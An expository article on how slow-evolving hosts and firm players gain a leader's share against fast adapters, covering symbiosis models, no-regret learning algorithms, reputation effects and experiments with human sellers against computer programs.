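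A miserly host must return more when the symbiont has a better alternative. Suppose again that $b = 4$ and $c = 1$, and that the symbiont could earn $v$ elsewhere after the cost and risk of moving. To keep it, the host must return at least $(1 + v)/4$ of the symbiont's help. If $v$ is 1, the host has to return half, so it earns 3.5 and the symbiont earns 1. If $v$ is 3, the host has to match the symbiont's help in full, and both earn 3. In that case the symbiont is still the fast side and best-responds to the host's rule, but the host's slowness no longer gets it a larger share.

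Selection could therefore favour hosts that make leaving harder. Frean and Abraham mention rhizobia, bacteria that supply legumes with nitrogen and live walled inside nodules on the plants' roots. The walls may only help the plant take up nitrogen, or they may also keep the bacteria from leaving.

A host can also make life outside it worse for potential symbionts. *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* describes a model in which a host captures members of a free-living species, which can spend resources on defence. If defence takes enough resources, a captive may reproduce better than a free individual that has to defend itself. The captive then benefits from staying, even though it would do best if it were free and the host did not exist. Once hosts pass their captives to their offspring, escape becomes much harder.

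Two other pressures keep real hosts from returning so little. A host that returns very little may be able to support fewer symbionts. The symbionts' incentive to help also becomes weak close to the threshold. If a host returns 26% of its symbionts' help in the example above, a fully helpful symbiont gains only 0.04 more than an idle one, a difference that random variation may swamp. A host needs to return enough above the threshold for its symbionts to evolve to help.

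### How confinement makes the host a leader

Each simulated host had its own symbionts, which was an advantage in addition to its slowness and responsive rule. In *A slowly evolving host moves first in symbiotic interactions*, Damore and Gore (2011) used a simple game-theoretic model to show that, if symbionts evolve much faster than hosts and each host interacts only with its own symbionts, evolution leads to the same outcome as a game in which the host moves first.

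In a well-mixed population, a host that demands more than its neighbours meets the same symbionts as they do. Those symbionts have adapted to the average host, so the demanding host does not benefit from the response its demand would eventually produce. When symbionts live in a single host, they adapt to that host during its lifetime, so selection among hosts favours the demands that do best after the symbionts have responded. Similarly, a patient seller reaches the leader's output by comparing outputs after its rival has responded to them.

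In the two-demand game, a host that asks for more gets 2 because its own symbionts evolve to ask for less, while a host that asks for less gets 1 because its symbionts evolve to ask for more. Hosts that ask for more therefore spread, whether *x* is above or below 1 and even if they are rare at first. In the Nash demand game with claims of 1, 5 and 9, a slow population that mixes freely with a fast one ends up with 9 only about 3% of the time. But a host with its own symbionts can claim 9 and get it, because symbionts that claim 1 do better inside that host than symbionts that claim 5 and get nothing.

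Damore and Gore report that the result also holds for continuous choices and for games with more than two players. The reversal in the 20-player game above therefore does not necessarily apply to hosts whose symbionts cannot mix. This matters for hosts such as corals, where one colony houses a great many algal cells.

Damore and Gore found that the slow host gains in mutualisms but loses in antagonisms. In antagonisms, as in matching pennies, the fast symbiont comes to exploit whatever the host does.

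A host whose symbionts can leave has to match what they could get elsewhere. If the symbionts move between hosts often enough, they will also adapt to the average host rather than to any particular one, and a host with an unusual rule will no longer get the response that makes the rule worthwhile.

### Four ways of being slow

Bergstrom and Lachmann's model uses a single number for each species' rate of evolution, but a species can evolve slowly for several reasons. It may have long generations, few mutations, or a small population, in which chance more often overrides selection. Selection may also be weak because success in the partnership has little effect on how many offspring an individual leaves.

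Veller and colleagues separated these causes in a model in which members of one finite population meet random members of another. They varied one cause at a time and held the others equal. Their mutualism game is the two-demand game with the actions relabelled. The table shows which population did better for two values of *x*. The short run is 50 generations. The long run is long enough that the starting mix no longer matters, assuming mutations are rare.

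| Cause of slowness | *x* = 1.5, short run | *x* = 1.5, long run | *x* = 0.5, short run | *x* = 0.5, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer generations | Slower | Neither | Faster | Neither |
| Fewer mutations | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Weaker selection | Slower | Faster | Faster | Slower |
| Smaller population | Slower | Faster | Faster | Slower |

In the short run, the results resemble Bergstrom and Lachmann's, and the effect is strongest under weak selection. So with *x* = 1.5, the species for which the partnership matters less gains the largest advantage. This looks as much like ordinary bargaining power as an advantage of slowness, since in many kinds of bargaining the party with less at stake can hold out more easily.

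In the long run, chance occasionally moves the two populations from one stable outcome to the other. This always begins with a change that selection opposes, and such changes spread more easily in a small population or under weak selection. When *x* is 1.5, the population with the larger demand usually drifts to the smaller one first, because this lowers its payoff only from 2 to 1.5. The other population then switches to the larger demand. A weakly selected population drifts this way more often, so it spends more of its time with the smaller share.

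When *x* is 0.5, the first step is usually that the population asking for less drifts into asking for more instead, and its payoff falls from 1 to 0 until the other side gives way. Weak selection now helps a population because it drifts into holding out more often than its partner does. In both cases, the weakly selected population's long-run result comes from its tendency to drift against its own interest rather than from its patience.

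Generation time and mutation rate have no long-run effect because their consequences cancel. A population that mutates more often produces the change that leads to its preferred outcome more often, but it also produces the change that leads away from it more often. In one set of calculations, both populations had 100 members and a selection strength of 0.15 on the model's scale. Raising one population's selection strength to 0.16 increased the ratio of time spent in its preferred outcome to time in the other by 35% when *x* was 1.5, and reduced it by 30% when *x* was 0.8. Changing relative mutation rates or generation times by ten orders of magnitude had a smaller effect.

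The time needed to reach the long run depends on population size. Veller and colleagues estimated that it takes about 1,000 to 10,000 generations when each population has 50 members. For larger populations under strong selection, the time grows exponentially with size, because the first step against selection becomes extremely unlikely. Such species settle into one outcome and stay there, so the short-run columns apply to them. The long-run columns apply better to small or subdivided populations, which Veller and colleagues note are common among mutualistic symbionts.

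### Evidence from living species

A test of these models would need to measure how fast each partner evolves and how they divide the benefit. Genome comparisons provide evidence about the speed of evolution. *Comparative genomics reveals convergent rates of evolution in ant–plant mutualisms* presents evidence that ants living in partnership with plants have higher rates of molecular evolution. It also discusses an earlier study of lichens, which are partnerships between fungi and algae or photosynthetic bacteria. That study found higher rates in the fungi too, but it covered only 1,550 letters of DNA, and the proposed explanation was that sunlight exposure causes more mutations.

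Models of the Red King effect predict how two mutualists will divide the benefit if one evolves more slowly than the other. They do not predict that mutualists will evolve slowly, so fast-evolving mutualists are not evidence against the effect. As Veller and colleagues point out, a whole population may gain from long generations while selection within it favours individuals with short ones. Bergstrom told the University of Washington that he did not expect natural selection to favour species that evolve slowly. Comparing plant-ants with other ants also does not show whether plant-ants evolve faster than their host plants.

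The rate of genome evolution is also an awkward measure of the kind of slowness that matters. The rate at which neutral changes accumulate in DNA depends on mutation rate and generation time, and hardly at all on population size, but in Veller and colleagues' model the first two have the weakest effects on how the benefit is divided. *Should we hail the Red King?*, which concerns the genomes of lichen-forming fungi, adds that coevolution becomes visible only if the relationship is tight and the species' effects on each other last long enough. Bacteria that live inside cells have some of the fastest-evolving genomes known, but their populations shrink and selection on them relaxes once they live there, so it is hard to tell why their genomes evolve so fast.

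The evidence that speed matters is better for antagonistic relationships. Veller and colleagues cite experiments in which bacteria that evolved alongside the viruses that attack them often had much higher mutation rates than bacteria that evolved without the viruses, which fits the Red Queen effect.

Researchers have long disputed the second half of the test, the division of benefits. Frean and Abraham developed their model partly to explain why so few endosymbionts seemed to gain anything from their hosts. Rhizobia reproduce well in the soil, but most hardly reproduce inside a root nodule. The algae that live in corals lose their cell walls and swimming tails, give up most of what they make by photosynthesis, and reproduce more slowly. Frean and Abraham also found no evidence that the fungi that feed plant roots get a reproductive benefit in return.

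*Production possibility frontiers in phototroph:heterotroph symbioses* objects to this argument. It criticises models that treat rhizobia, coral algae and root fungi as if they behaved the same way, and it disputes that the changes in coral algae are losses. An alga inside a coral has little use for a swimming tail, so doing without one may save resources. Slower reproduction is harder to explain as a benefit, but it could still be worthwhile if the algae survive much better inside the coral than outside it.

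Biologists have mostly measured what hosts gain from symbiosis. According to *Experimental Evolution as an Underutilized Tool for Studying Beneficial Animal–Microbe Interactions*, many studies have shown that microbes benefit their hosts, but few have shown that hosts benefit their microbes. This shortage would be expected if symbionts were enslaved, but studies may also have missed gains because the fitness of a microbe inside another organism is hard to measure.

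Differences within a single pair of species also suggest that speed is only part of the explanation. Minter, Lowe and colleagues (2018), in *Variation and asymmetry in host-symbiont dependence in a microbial symbiosis*, combined different strains of the single-celled organism *Paramecium bursaria* and its algal partner, *Chlorella*. In some pairings the association was optional, while in others each partner depended on the other. A general difference in speed between the two species cannot explain why their strains vary so much, although dependence is not the same as a share of the benefit.

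The most recent model, from Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova's *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts* (2026), covers partners that cannot live without each other. In this model, the symbiont usually evolves to exploit the host, and faster mutation or turnover in the symbiont makes this more likely. The host also evolves to exploit the symbiont, but often ends up no better off than before.

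In their model, selection works in two directions. Inside a host, symbionts that give less reproduce faster than their neighbours. Among hosts, those with helpful symbionts leave more offspring. If there are $N$ hosts with $K$ symbionts each, and a host takes in a symbiont from outside with probability $m$ per generation, helpful symbionts win only when

$$\alpha N > \beta\,(2Nm + K)$$

where $\alpha$ measures how much a symbiont's help raises the host's success and $\beta$ how much withholding it raises the symbiont's own. Suppose that the two are equal and each host has 1,000 symbionts. If hosts pass their symbionts only to their offspring, so that $m = 0$, helpful symbionts win when there are more than 1,000 hosts. If $m$ is 0.25, the number rises to 2,000. Once $m$ reaches 0.5, no number of hosts is enough.

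This appears to contradict Frean and Abraham, whose fast symbionts ended up serving their hosts even though every new host started with random symbionts. The results differ mainly because the hosts follow different rules. In Lynch and colleagues' model, a host treats all its symbionts the same, so it cannot reward the helpful ones. Cooperation also collapsed in Frean and Abraham's model when they similarly restricted hosts to responding to the average across their symbionts. A slow host therefore needs to be able to treat each symbiont according to what it does. Otherwise, faster evolution is more likely to help the symbiont than to enslave it.

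Lynch and colleagues also question how good codependence is as evidence of benefit. Two species may become unable to live apart because each has lost functions that the other provides, even though neither does better than its free-living ancestors did. They argue that researchers have yet to demonstrate an energetic gain over those ancestors for either partner. If so, biologists may not yet have measured the benefit of which the host receives a large share in Frean and Abraham's model.

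None of these studies of living species measured both the partners' relative rates of evolution and their shares of the benefit. *The extended phenotypes of marine symbioses*, a review of partnerships between corals and algae, calls for data on genetic diversity and population structure in both partners to test Red King models. Based on the miser model, it would also help to record whether the host can treat individual symbionts differently and how well a symbiont would do if it left. Comparing partnerships could then separate the effect of the host's slow evolution from the effects of its rule and of the symbiont's confinement.

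## Holding a fixed strategy against a learning algorithm

Researchers can look up how a learning algorithm adapts to its opponent, without having to infer it as biologists do for a symbiont and its host. They can therefore calculate how much a player gains by holding one strategy against such an algorithm, and how long the gain takes to appear.

### The cost of teaching a partner

In the two-demand game with *x* = 1, a learner that best-responds to the last *m* moves asks for more when the other player has always yielded. The learner collects 2 in every round, and the other player collects 1.

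Now the other player starts asking for more every round. The learner also keeps asking for more until the other player's demands fill more than half of its memory, so both get nothing for about *m*/2 rounds. Then the learner yields, and the other player gets 2 per round instead of 1. The other player needs about *m*/2 more rounds to recover what it lost, so it breaks even after about *m* rounds, or about 1,000 if the learner remembers 1,000 moves.

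The firm player's loss also depends on *x*, because the learner yields once the share of demands in its memory exceeds (2 − *x*)/(3 − *x*). With *x* = 1.5, the collisions last for about *m*/3 rounds and the firm player breaks even after 2*m*/3 rounds. With *x* = 0, both numbers double.

If the learner remembers everything, the losses from turning firm depend on how long the two have already played. A player who turns firm after yielding for *n* rounds endures about *n* collisions and breaks even only after 2*n* rounds. Being firm from the start loses much less.

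A learner with a short memory takes few rounds to teach, but it starts asking for more again if the firm player yields for more than *m*/2 rounds. The firm player also has to keep up its demand during the collisions, when yielding would have scored 1 instead of 0. A slow player that follows its own gradient would drift towards yielding during these collisions.

### Holding firm against a no-regret learner

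A learner that always picks the action with the best record is easy to exploit. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, gives the example of a learner with two actions, where whichever it picks yields 0 and the other yields 1. Over *n* rounds the learner gets 0, but it would have got about *n*/2 by sticking to either action. An opponent can do this to any learner whose choices are fully predictable, so designers make their algorithms choose partly at random.

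They measure the result by its regret. If $p_t(a)$ is what action $a$ would have paid in round $t$, and $c_t$ is the action that the learner chose, its average regret after $n$ rounds is

$$\max_a\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(p_t(a) - p_t(c_t)\bigr)$$

This is the gap between what the best single action would have earned and what the learner did earn. A no-regret learner is an algorithm whose average regret tends to zero, or below, whatever the other side does. A standard example is exponential weights, also called multiplicative weights or Hedge. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to

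$$(1+\eta)^{U_a/h}$$

where $U_a$ is the total that the action would have earned so far, $h$ is the highest possible payoff and $\eta$ is the learning rate. With $k$ actions and a suitable learning rate, Hartline shows, its average regret is at most $2h\sqrt{(\ln k)/n}$.

This limits how long the learner can resist a firm player. If the other side always makes the larger demand in the two-demand game with *x* = 1, yielding would have earned the learner 1 in every round, so each collision adds 1 to its total regret. Over 10,000 rounds, the formula caps total regret at 333. The learner therefore collides at most 333 times on average, and the firm player averages at least 1.93 per round, close to the leader's payoff of 2.

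The actual number of collisions is about 167 if the learner starts without any history. A much higher learning rate of 0.1 reduces this to about 15, but it also weakens the learner's guarantee against opponents who keep changing their play.

Deng and colleagues proved that this works in nearly all games with finitely many actions. Let $V$ be the Stackelberg value and $T$ the number of rounds. For any $\varepsilon$ above zero, however small, a player who knows the game can choose a fixed strategy that earns a total of at least

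$$(V - \varepsilon)\,T - o(T)$$

against any no-regret learner. The term $o(T)$ stands for a loss that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so it disappears from the average in the long run.

The proof starts from the leader's best strategy and the learner's reply to it. The learner may be indifferent between that reply and others that suit the leader less, so the leader shifts its strategy slightly to make the desired reply better for the learner than any other by at least $g > 0$ per round. This lowers the leader's payoff by at most $\varepsilon$ per round. Every other reply now adds at least $g$ to the learner's regret, so a learner with total regret $R$ can have given other replies in at most $R/g$ rounds. Since $R$ grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, the learner gives the desired reply in almost every round. Similarly, Frean and Abraham's miser returned "just over"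 a quarter of its symbionts' help because a symbiont would have been indifferent at exactly a quarter.

A smaller shift reduces the leader's payoff less per round but also gives the learner less reason to choose the desired reply, so the leader may have to wait longer. Sometimes no shift can make the desired reply strictly better for the learner. For example, a leader in the Nash demand game might claim all 10 and hope that the learner claims 0, but claiming 5 is never worse for the learner than claiming 0. Deng and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated, which means that no mix of the other actions always does at least as well.

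### Getting more than a leader's payoff

A fixed strategy cannot earn more than $V$ in the long run, because the learner ends up best-responding to it. But a leader who changes strategy at the right time can sometimes do better. Deng and colleagues show this with a game like the one below, except that one of the learner's payoffs is a very small number in their version and 0.1 here. The table lists the leader's payoff first and the learner's second.

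| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Leader plays Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader would like to play Bottom against Right. But if it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner does best by playing Mid, and the leader loses 2. If it plays Bottom exactly half the time, Right is a best response and the leader averages 0. No fixed strategy does better, so $V$ is 0.

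Suppose the leader plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, against a learner that plays whichever action has the highest total payoff so far. During the first half, the learner settles on Left, and Mid's total falls to −500. After the leader switches to Bottom, Left loses its small lead within about 50 rounds. Mid is now the best reply, but its total takes all 500 rounds to recover. The learner therefore plays Right for about 450 rounds, and the leader averages 0.9 per round.

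The learner has no regret at the end. It earned a total of 0, and it would also have earned 0 by always playing Right or always playing Mid, and −450 by always playing Left. Yet it would have gained 450 by playing Mid in the rounds when it played Right. Swap regret counts such missed gains by comparing the learner's payoff with what it could have earned by replacing each action with another every time it played that action. A no-swap-regret learner is one whose average swap regret also tends to zero.

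Deng and colleagues proved that no strategy, fixed or changing, can average more than $V$ against a no-swap-regret learner in the long run. This follows from grouping the rounds by the learner's action. Across the rounds when the learner played Mid, for example, the leader played some mix of its own actions. Mid must have been nearly a best response to that mix, or the learner would have swap regret. The leader's average in those rounds is therefore at most about $V$, and the same is true for every other action.

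The learner in the example is a simple mean-based learner, an algorithm that rarely plays any action whose total payoff has fallen well behind another's. Exponential weights and many other common no-regret algorithms are mean-based. Their long memory lets the leader get more than $V$ here, because the payoffs from the first half keep them from playing Mid.

Deng and colleagues found that this kind of manipulation cannot earn more than $V$ against a no-regret learner if the learner has only two actions, or if one side's gain is always the other's loss. In the bargaining games discussed so far, $V$ is already the highest payoff in the game, so manipulation cannot earn more there either.

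A good sequence of changes may also be very hard to find. A leader who knows both players' payoffs can quickly compute the best fixed strategy. But in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) proved that no efficient program can come close to the best sequence in every game against mean-based learners, unless P = NP. That would mean every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, which most computer scientists doubt. Researchers had already proved a similar result for exponential weights. The new proof covers a much wider class of learners and holds even if the leader may randomise in every round.

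No-swap-regret learning protects against manipulation but does not stop the other player from leading. In *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) found that two players would both be content to use no-swap-regret algorithms only if some outcome gives each player its Stackelberg value. In the two-demand game, each player's Stackelberg value is 2, but no outcome gives both players 2. At least one player would therefore gain by dropping its algorithm and always asking for more. If both do this, they both get nothing.

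### A reputation for never yielding

A firm player can also get close to the leader's payoff against opponents who reason about it instead of averaging its past moves. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, studied a long-lived player who faces a series of opponents, each of whom plays once after seeing all earlier play. The opponents think the long-lived player might, even if this is very unlikely, be a committed type who always plays the single action a leader would choose. Levine and Fudenberg proved that a patient enough long-lived player gets at least close to the leader's payoff in every Nash equilibrium.

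Let $\mu$ be the probability that the first opponent assigns to the committed type. Let $q$ be a probability high enough that opponents who expect the committed action with at least that probability are sure to best-respond to it. In his lecture notes *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, Wolitzky (2024) shows that, if the long-lived player always takes the committed action, the number of opponents who fail to best-respond to it is at most

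$$K = \frac{\log \mu}{\log q}$$

In the two-demand game with *x* = 1, $q$ is just over a half. An opponent who does not yield must have thought that the larger demand was no more likely than the smaller one. When the larger demand comes anyway, the probability of the committed type at least doubles. Starting from 1%, it reaches at least 64% after six doublings, and a seventh would take it above 100%, so at most six opponents can fail to yield. If the starting probability is one in a million, at most 19 can.

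The player only needs its opponents to expect the demand. It does not have to be committed, or even convince anyone that it is. The loss from teaching opponents to expect the demand also grows much more slowly than the loss from teaching a learner with a full memory, which has to see as many demands as it has seen concessions.

Patience matters because the collisions may all come at the start. If the player values each round's payoff 1% less than the previous round's, six initial collisions reduce its average payoff from 2 to about 1.88. If it values each round's payoff 20% less, the average falls to about 0.52, which is less than the 1 it would have got by yielding. A 20% chance that the relationship ends after each round has the same effect. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) stresses that the long-lived player has to expect, with high probability, to play for very many rounds.

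Reputations can also disappear over time. Wolitzky describes a result by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson for opponents who see the long-lived player's actions only imperfectly. Once these opponents firmly expect the committed action, they attribute an occasional lapse to noise, which tempts the player to lapse. The player eventually loses its reputation if the committed action is not a best response to the opponents' reply. This condition holds for the leading seller who brings 1/2 to market, but not for a player who asks for more in the two-demand game.

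### Finding the strategy to hold

A firm player has to know which strategy to hold, and this usually depends on the other side's payoffs. A player who claims 9 out of 10 assumes the other side would rather have 1 than nothing. If the other side can get 2 elsewhere, the two will never agree, and the player should have held out for slightly less than 8.

The player could try several strategies to see how the learner replies to each, but a learner with a long memory also responds to earlier rounds. Brown and colleagues therefore have the player hold each test strategy until it dominates the learner's memory. If the first test lasts 10 rounds and each later test must last as long as all the earlier ones combined, twenty tests take more than five million rounds. With a learner that remembers only the last 100 rounds, they take at most 2,000.

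Brown and colleagues proved that such a difference is sometimes unavoidable. They constructed games in which, against a learner using a certain mean-based algorithm, finding the leader's strategy takes a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of the leader's actions. Against any no-swap-regret learner, it takes far fewer rounds. In these games, the learner has safe actions that do fairly well against several of the leader's strategies and give the leader a payoff of zero. A mean-based learner keeps choosing these actions until a single leader strategy dominates the whole history of play.

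A player who doesn't know the learner's payoffs may be unable to reach its Stackelberg value even with unlimited time. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) construct a case in which the player knows only that the learner has one of two possible sets of payoffs. Whatever method the player uses, some no-regret learner can prevent it from reaching its Stackelberg value in one of the two games. A no-regret learner can have some regret as long as the total grows more slowly than the number of rounds, and it can use this freedom to hide which payoffs it has. Brown and colleagues' positive results assume more about the learner, namely that its regret stays low at every point in time or over every stretch of rounds.

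Zhang and colleagues also show that the player does not need to know the learner's payoffs exactly. It can spend a small share of the rounds estimating them, then hold a strategy that brings about the desired reply even if the estimate is slightly wrong. They prove that this works for two kinds of learner when the player knows something about how they update. One has only two actions and always adjusts in the direction that raises its payoff. The other uses a standard algorithm with known settings. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) similarly studies how a player could use advice about the learner's algorithm to find its own strategy efficiently.

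A partner that best-responds perfectly can also make it hard for the leader to find a good strategy. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Online Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Omniscient Follower*, give the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes aggressively. Other drivers brake or swerve to avoid a crash, so the car's software learns that the manoeuvre is safe. Zhao and colleagues call this the "curse of expertise" and show that it can make the leader's learning exponentially slower, even in games where both players want the same outcome.

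### Partners who look ahead

A partner that expects a long relationship has a reason to accept a loss now to change how the firm player behaves later. The learners above have no such reason because they respond to past play, and neither do the opponents in Levine and Fudenberg's model, because they play only once.

In the two-demand game, such a partner may hold out if it expects the firm player to give way eventually, and how long it holds out depends on its patience. If it values each round 1% less than the one before, holding out is worthwhile for up to 68 collisions. If it values each round 10% less, the limit is six. A firm player that also values each round 1% less will likewise hold out for up to 68 collisions in the hope that the partner yields. Wolitzky notes that with equal patience and uncertainty on both sides, the reputation result can fail even in games where both players would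 like the same outcome.

Being much more patient than the partner does not always solve the problem. The partner may see the firm player take the same action a hundred times and still not know what would happen if it yielded. It might suspect that the firm player would then switch to an action that hurts it, and it cannot find out without yielding. In the market with two sellers, this fear could be reasonable because a follower who yields earns 0.0625, which the leader could reduce to zero by flooding the market.

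In the two-demand game with *x* = 1, the partner can yield without risk, because a player who yields gets 1 whatever the other does. Wolitzky cites a result by Schmidt for games in which the firm player's action holds the partner to the lowest payoff it can be forced to accept. In such games, a sufficiently patient firm player can secure the payoff it gets when the partner best-responds. Firmness therefore works better in the two-demand game than in the market, provided that the firm player is much more patient than its partner.

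A far-sighted partner can also mislead a leader who is still looking for the right strategy. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) analyses followers who act as if they had someone else's payoffs, so that the leader learns the best strategy against the wrong opponent. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) shows that there is no limit to how much a follower can gain in this way. In the two-demand game, a follower could behave as if it preferred a collision to yielding. The leader would find that asking for more never works and settle for asking for less, so the follower would in effect become the leader.

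A leader can make pretence less attractive to a follower by reacting slowly. If the follower values each round 10% less than the one before, a payoff 100 rounds away is worth less than 1/30,000 of the same payoff now. So if the leader waits 100 rounds before acting on what it sees, the follower does best by responding almost honestly. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) likewise treats followers who discount the future as approximate best-responders, which allows a leader to learn from them. The approach depends on the follower being less patient than the leader.

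If both sides are equally patient, the leader may do best not to react. Suppose a seller offers one unit in each of 100 rounds to a buyer who values every unit at either 4 or 10, with equal probability. A fixed price of 10 earns the seller 500 on average. The seller might instead start at 10 and drop to 4 for good if the buyer refuses. This would earn 698 on average if buyers answered honestly. But a buyer with the higher value gains 594 by refusing once, so both kinds of buyer refuse, and the seller earns only 396. Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, call the general result the No Learning Theorem. If a patient buyer's value never changes, no pricing policy beats offering the best single-round price every time.

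Albert and colleagues argue that pricing is unusual in this respect. They proved that in games with randomly drawn payoffs, the probability that a leader can gain by learning about a fully strategic follower approaches 1 as the number of possible follower types grows. But randomly drawn payoffs may not resemble those in real bargaining, and the proof shows only that the leader can do better than with its best fixed strategy, which may still be worse than if it knew the follower's type. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) cites proofs that a leader cannot always approximate its Stackelberg value when the learner is strategic or noisy.

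Albert and colleagues' leader also commits to its whole policy in advance, including how it will use what it learns. Its moves can depend on the follower's behaviour, but the rule for choosing them has to stay fixed. Without this commitment, the follower has more reason to hide information. For example, a worker may hold back to avoid a more demanding schedule later.

A leader using such a rule can sometimes do much better against a far-sighted partner than with any fixed move. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns (2024), in *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games*, show how to construct one when the leader knows the partner's payoffs. The leader puts the partner's worst rounds first and its rewards last, and uses threats to keep the partner from deviating.

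In the prisoner's dilemma from the miser example, a player who helps loses 1 and the other player gains 4. A leader who always makes the same move gets at most 0. The leader can do better by announcing a plan for 100 rounds. For the first 74 rounds, only the partner helps. Both help for the next 25, and only the leader helps in the last round. If the partner ever fails to do its part, the leader never helps again. A partner that follows the plan gets a total of 5, compared with 0 if it refuses at the start. The leader gets 370, or 3.7 per round.

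The same plan would fail against a partner that considers only the current round, because helping would reduce its payoff by 1 and bring no reward for a long time. Such a partner needs an immediate reward, as in the miser's rule, which gives a host up to 3.75.

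## Experiments and market evidence on holding firm

If holding still pays against a fast best-responder, people should be able to profit from it without knowing any theory. *Rage Against the Machines* (Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues, 2008) tested this with 681 people, using the two-seller market on a larger scale. The price was 109 minus the total quantity, and each unit cost 1 to make. Two sellers who best-respond to each other sell 36 units each and earn 1,296 per round. A leader sells 54 and earns 1,458, while its follower sells 27 and earns 729.

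### People against programs

Each person played 40 rounds against one of five programs, knowing that the other seller was a computer with a fixed algorithm but not which algorithm. Fifty of them played for money in a laboratory in Bonn, and the rest played online for a place in a public ranking. Many came back for another game. The table gives average quantities for the laboratory and the main online group.

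| How the program chose its quantity | Online: people | Online: program | Laboratory: people | Laboratory: program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the person's last quantity | 52.0 | 27.8 | 48.7 | 29.3 |
| Best response to all the person's past quantities | 46.1 | 31.9 | 41.3 | 33.8 |
| Steps of 4 units, reversed when profit fell | 49.0 | 32.1 | 38.5 | 35.0 |
| More often whatever had earned well before | 47.5 | 35.7 | 42.8 | 37.6 |
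| Copy of whichever quantity had just earned more | 46.4 | 48.4 | 40.3 | 45.4 |

Against the program that best-responded to their last quantity, people produced close to the leader's quantity of 54, and the program cut its output almost to the follower's 27. But first-time players earned slightly less than 1,296 on average, while returning players earned more than that.

Unsteadiness probably explains much of the shortfall. Somebody who sold exactly 52 in every round would have earned about 1,456, almost the leader's full profit. But because the program always replied to the previous round's quantity, somebody who averaged 52 while varying at random around it, with a standard deviation of 13, would have earned just under 1,296. Only 19% of first-time players sold at least 50 in at least 36 of the 40 rounds, compared with 32% of returning players. The most successful player against this program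 sold 55 in every round.

One player did slightly better than holding quantity fixed by selling roughly 108, 70, 54 and 42 units in a repeating cycle. The player lost 108 in the round when selling 108 units flooded the market, but this drove the program out in the next round. The player then earned about 2,660, 1,890 and 1,638 as the program gradually returned. The cycle averages 1,520 per round, compared with 1,458 for a leader, and Dürsch and colleagues report that the best possible cycle yields only 2 more. The player's comments on two of the games were "tried to trick him" and "tricked him". As in the game that Deng and colleagues constructed, a well-timed change can beat any fixed strategy, but here the gain is only about 4%.

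A longer memory gave a program some protection. The program that best-responded to all past quantities reduced its own quantity more gradually, and its profit settled above 1,000, well over a follower's 729. In forty rounds, a player has little time to recover the profit lost while teaching such an opponent.

Holding firm failed against the program that copied the more profitable quantity. Both sellers get the same price, so whoever sells more earns more as long as the price covers the cost. When a person sold 54, the program soon sold 54 too, and neither earned anything. First-time players earned less than half as much against this program as against the best-responder, and the program earned more than they did. It adapted as quickly as the best-responder but matched high quantities rather than cutting its own. Some returning players learned to sell little and let the program copy that.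 The share who sold at most 30 in each of the first five rounds rose from 1% to 16%.

The highest scores had little to do with firmness. Nine of the top ten players faced the program that repeated whatever had earned well. This program sometimes got stuck by chance on a very low quantity. The overall winner played against a copy stuck at around 10 units, earned 2,117 per round, and described the strategy as a rule of thumb. On average, first-time players did worse against this program than against the best-responder.

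People played less aggressively when their pay depended on the results. Across all five programs, they sold an average of 42.3 units in the laboratory and 48.7 online. When Dürsch and colleagues repeated the laboratory sessions with a flat payment of 10 euros, the average rose to 47.7, so the difference came mainly from the incentives, not the location. The online results may therefore overstate how aggressively people play when their income depends on the outcome.

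People also treat programs differently from other people. In an earlier experiment by Huck, Normann and Oechssler with two human sellers in a similar market, the average quantity was about 9% below the equilibrium. Against programs, it was 33% above the equilibrium overall and 17% above in the laboratory. Dürsch and colleagues suggest that people may care about fairness towards other humans or fear retaliation. People may also expect humans to be more stubborn than a simple program. If so, they push an opponent because it has a reputation for adapting.

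### People against people

Economists use the term strategic teaching for accepting a loss now to change how an opponent behaves later. Terracol and Vaksmann (2009), in *Dumbing down rational players*, looked for it in an experiment where 76 people in Paris played 30 rounds of the game below against each other. The table lists the first player's payoff and then the second's. The experiment labelled the actions only with letters.

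| | Second asks for more | Second asks for less | Second takes the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First asks for more** | 10, 20 | 44, 46 | 35, 40 |
| **First asks for less** | 30, 60 | 40, 52 | 40, 52 |
| **First takes the middle** | 22, 46 | 40, 52 | 40, 52 |

Each player does best as the only one who asks for more. Compared with both taking the middle, the second player gains 8 from this and the first player gains 4.

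If the first player keeps asking for more, the second gets 46 by yielding and 20 by colliding, so holding firm loses 26 in each collision. Leading earns 14 more per round than yielding, so the second player needs almost two rounds of leading to make up for each collision. Over thirty rounds, the second player can recover from a fair number of collisions, but not if the first player is equally determined.

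In Terracol and Vaksmann's experiment, 40 people kept the same partner throughout, and 36 got a randomly chosen partner in each round. Before choosing, each player estimated how likely their partner was to take each action, and earned a small reward for accuracy. The researchers could therefore see when a player knowingly gave up an immediate gain. The most common case was asking for more when the player's own prediction implied that asking for less would pay better. This kind of deviation also reduced the player's expected payoff the most, so it is hard to attribute to carelessness.

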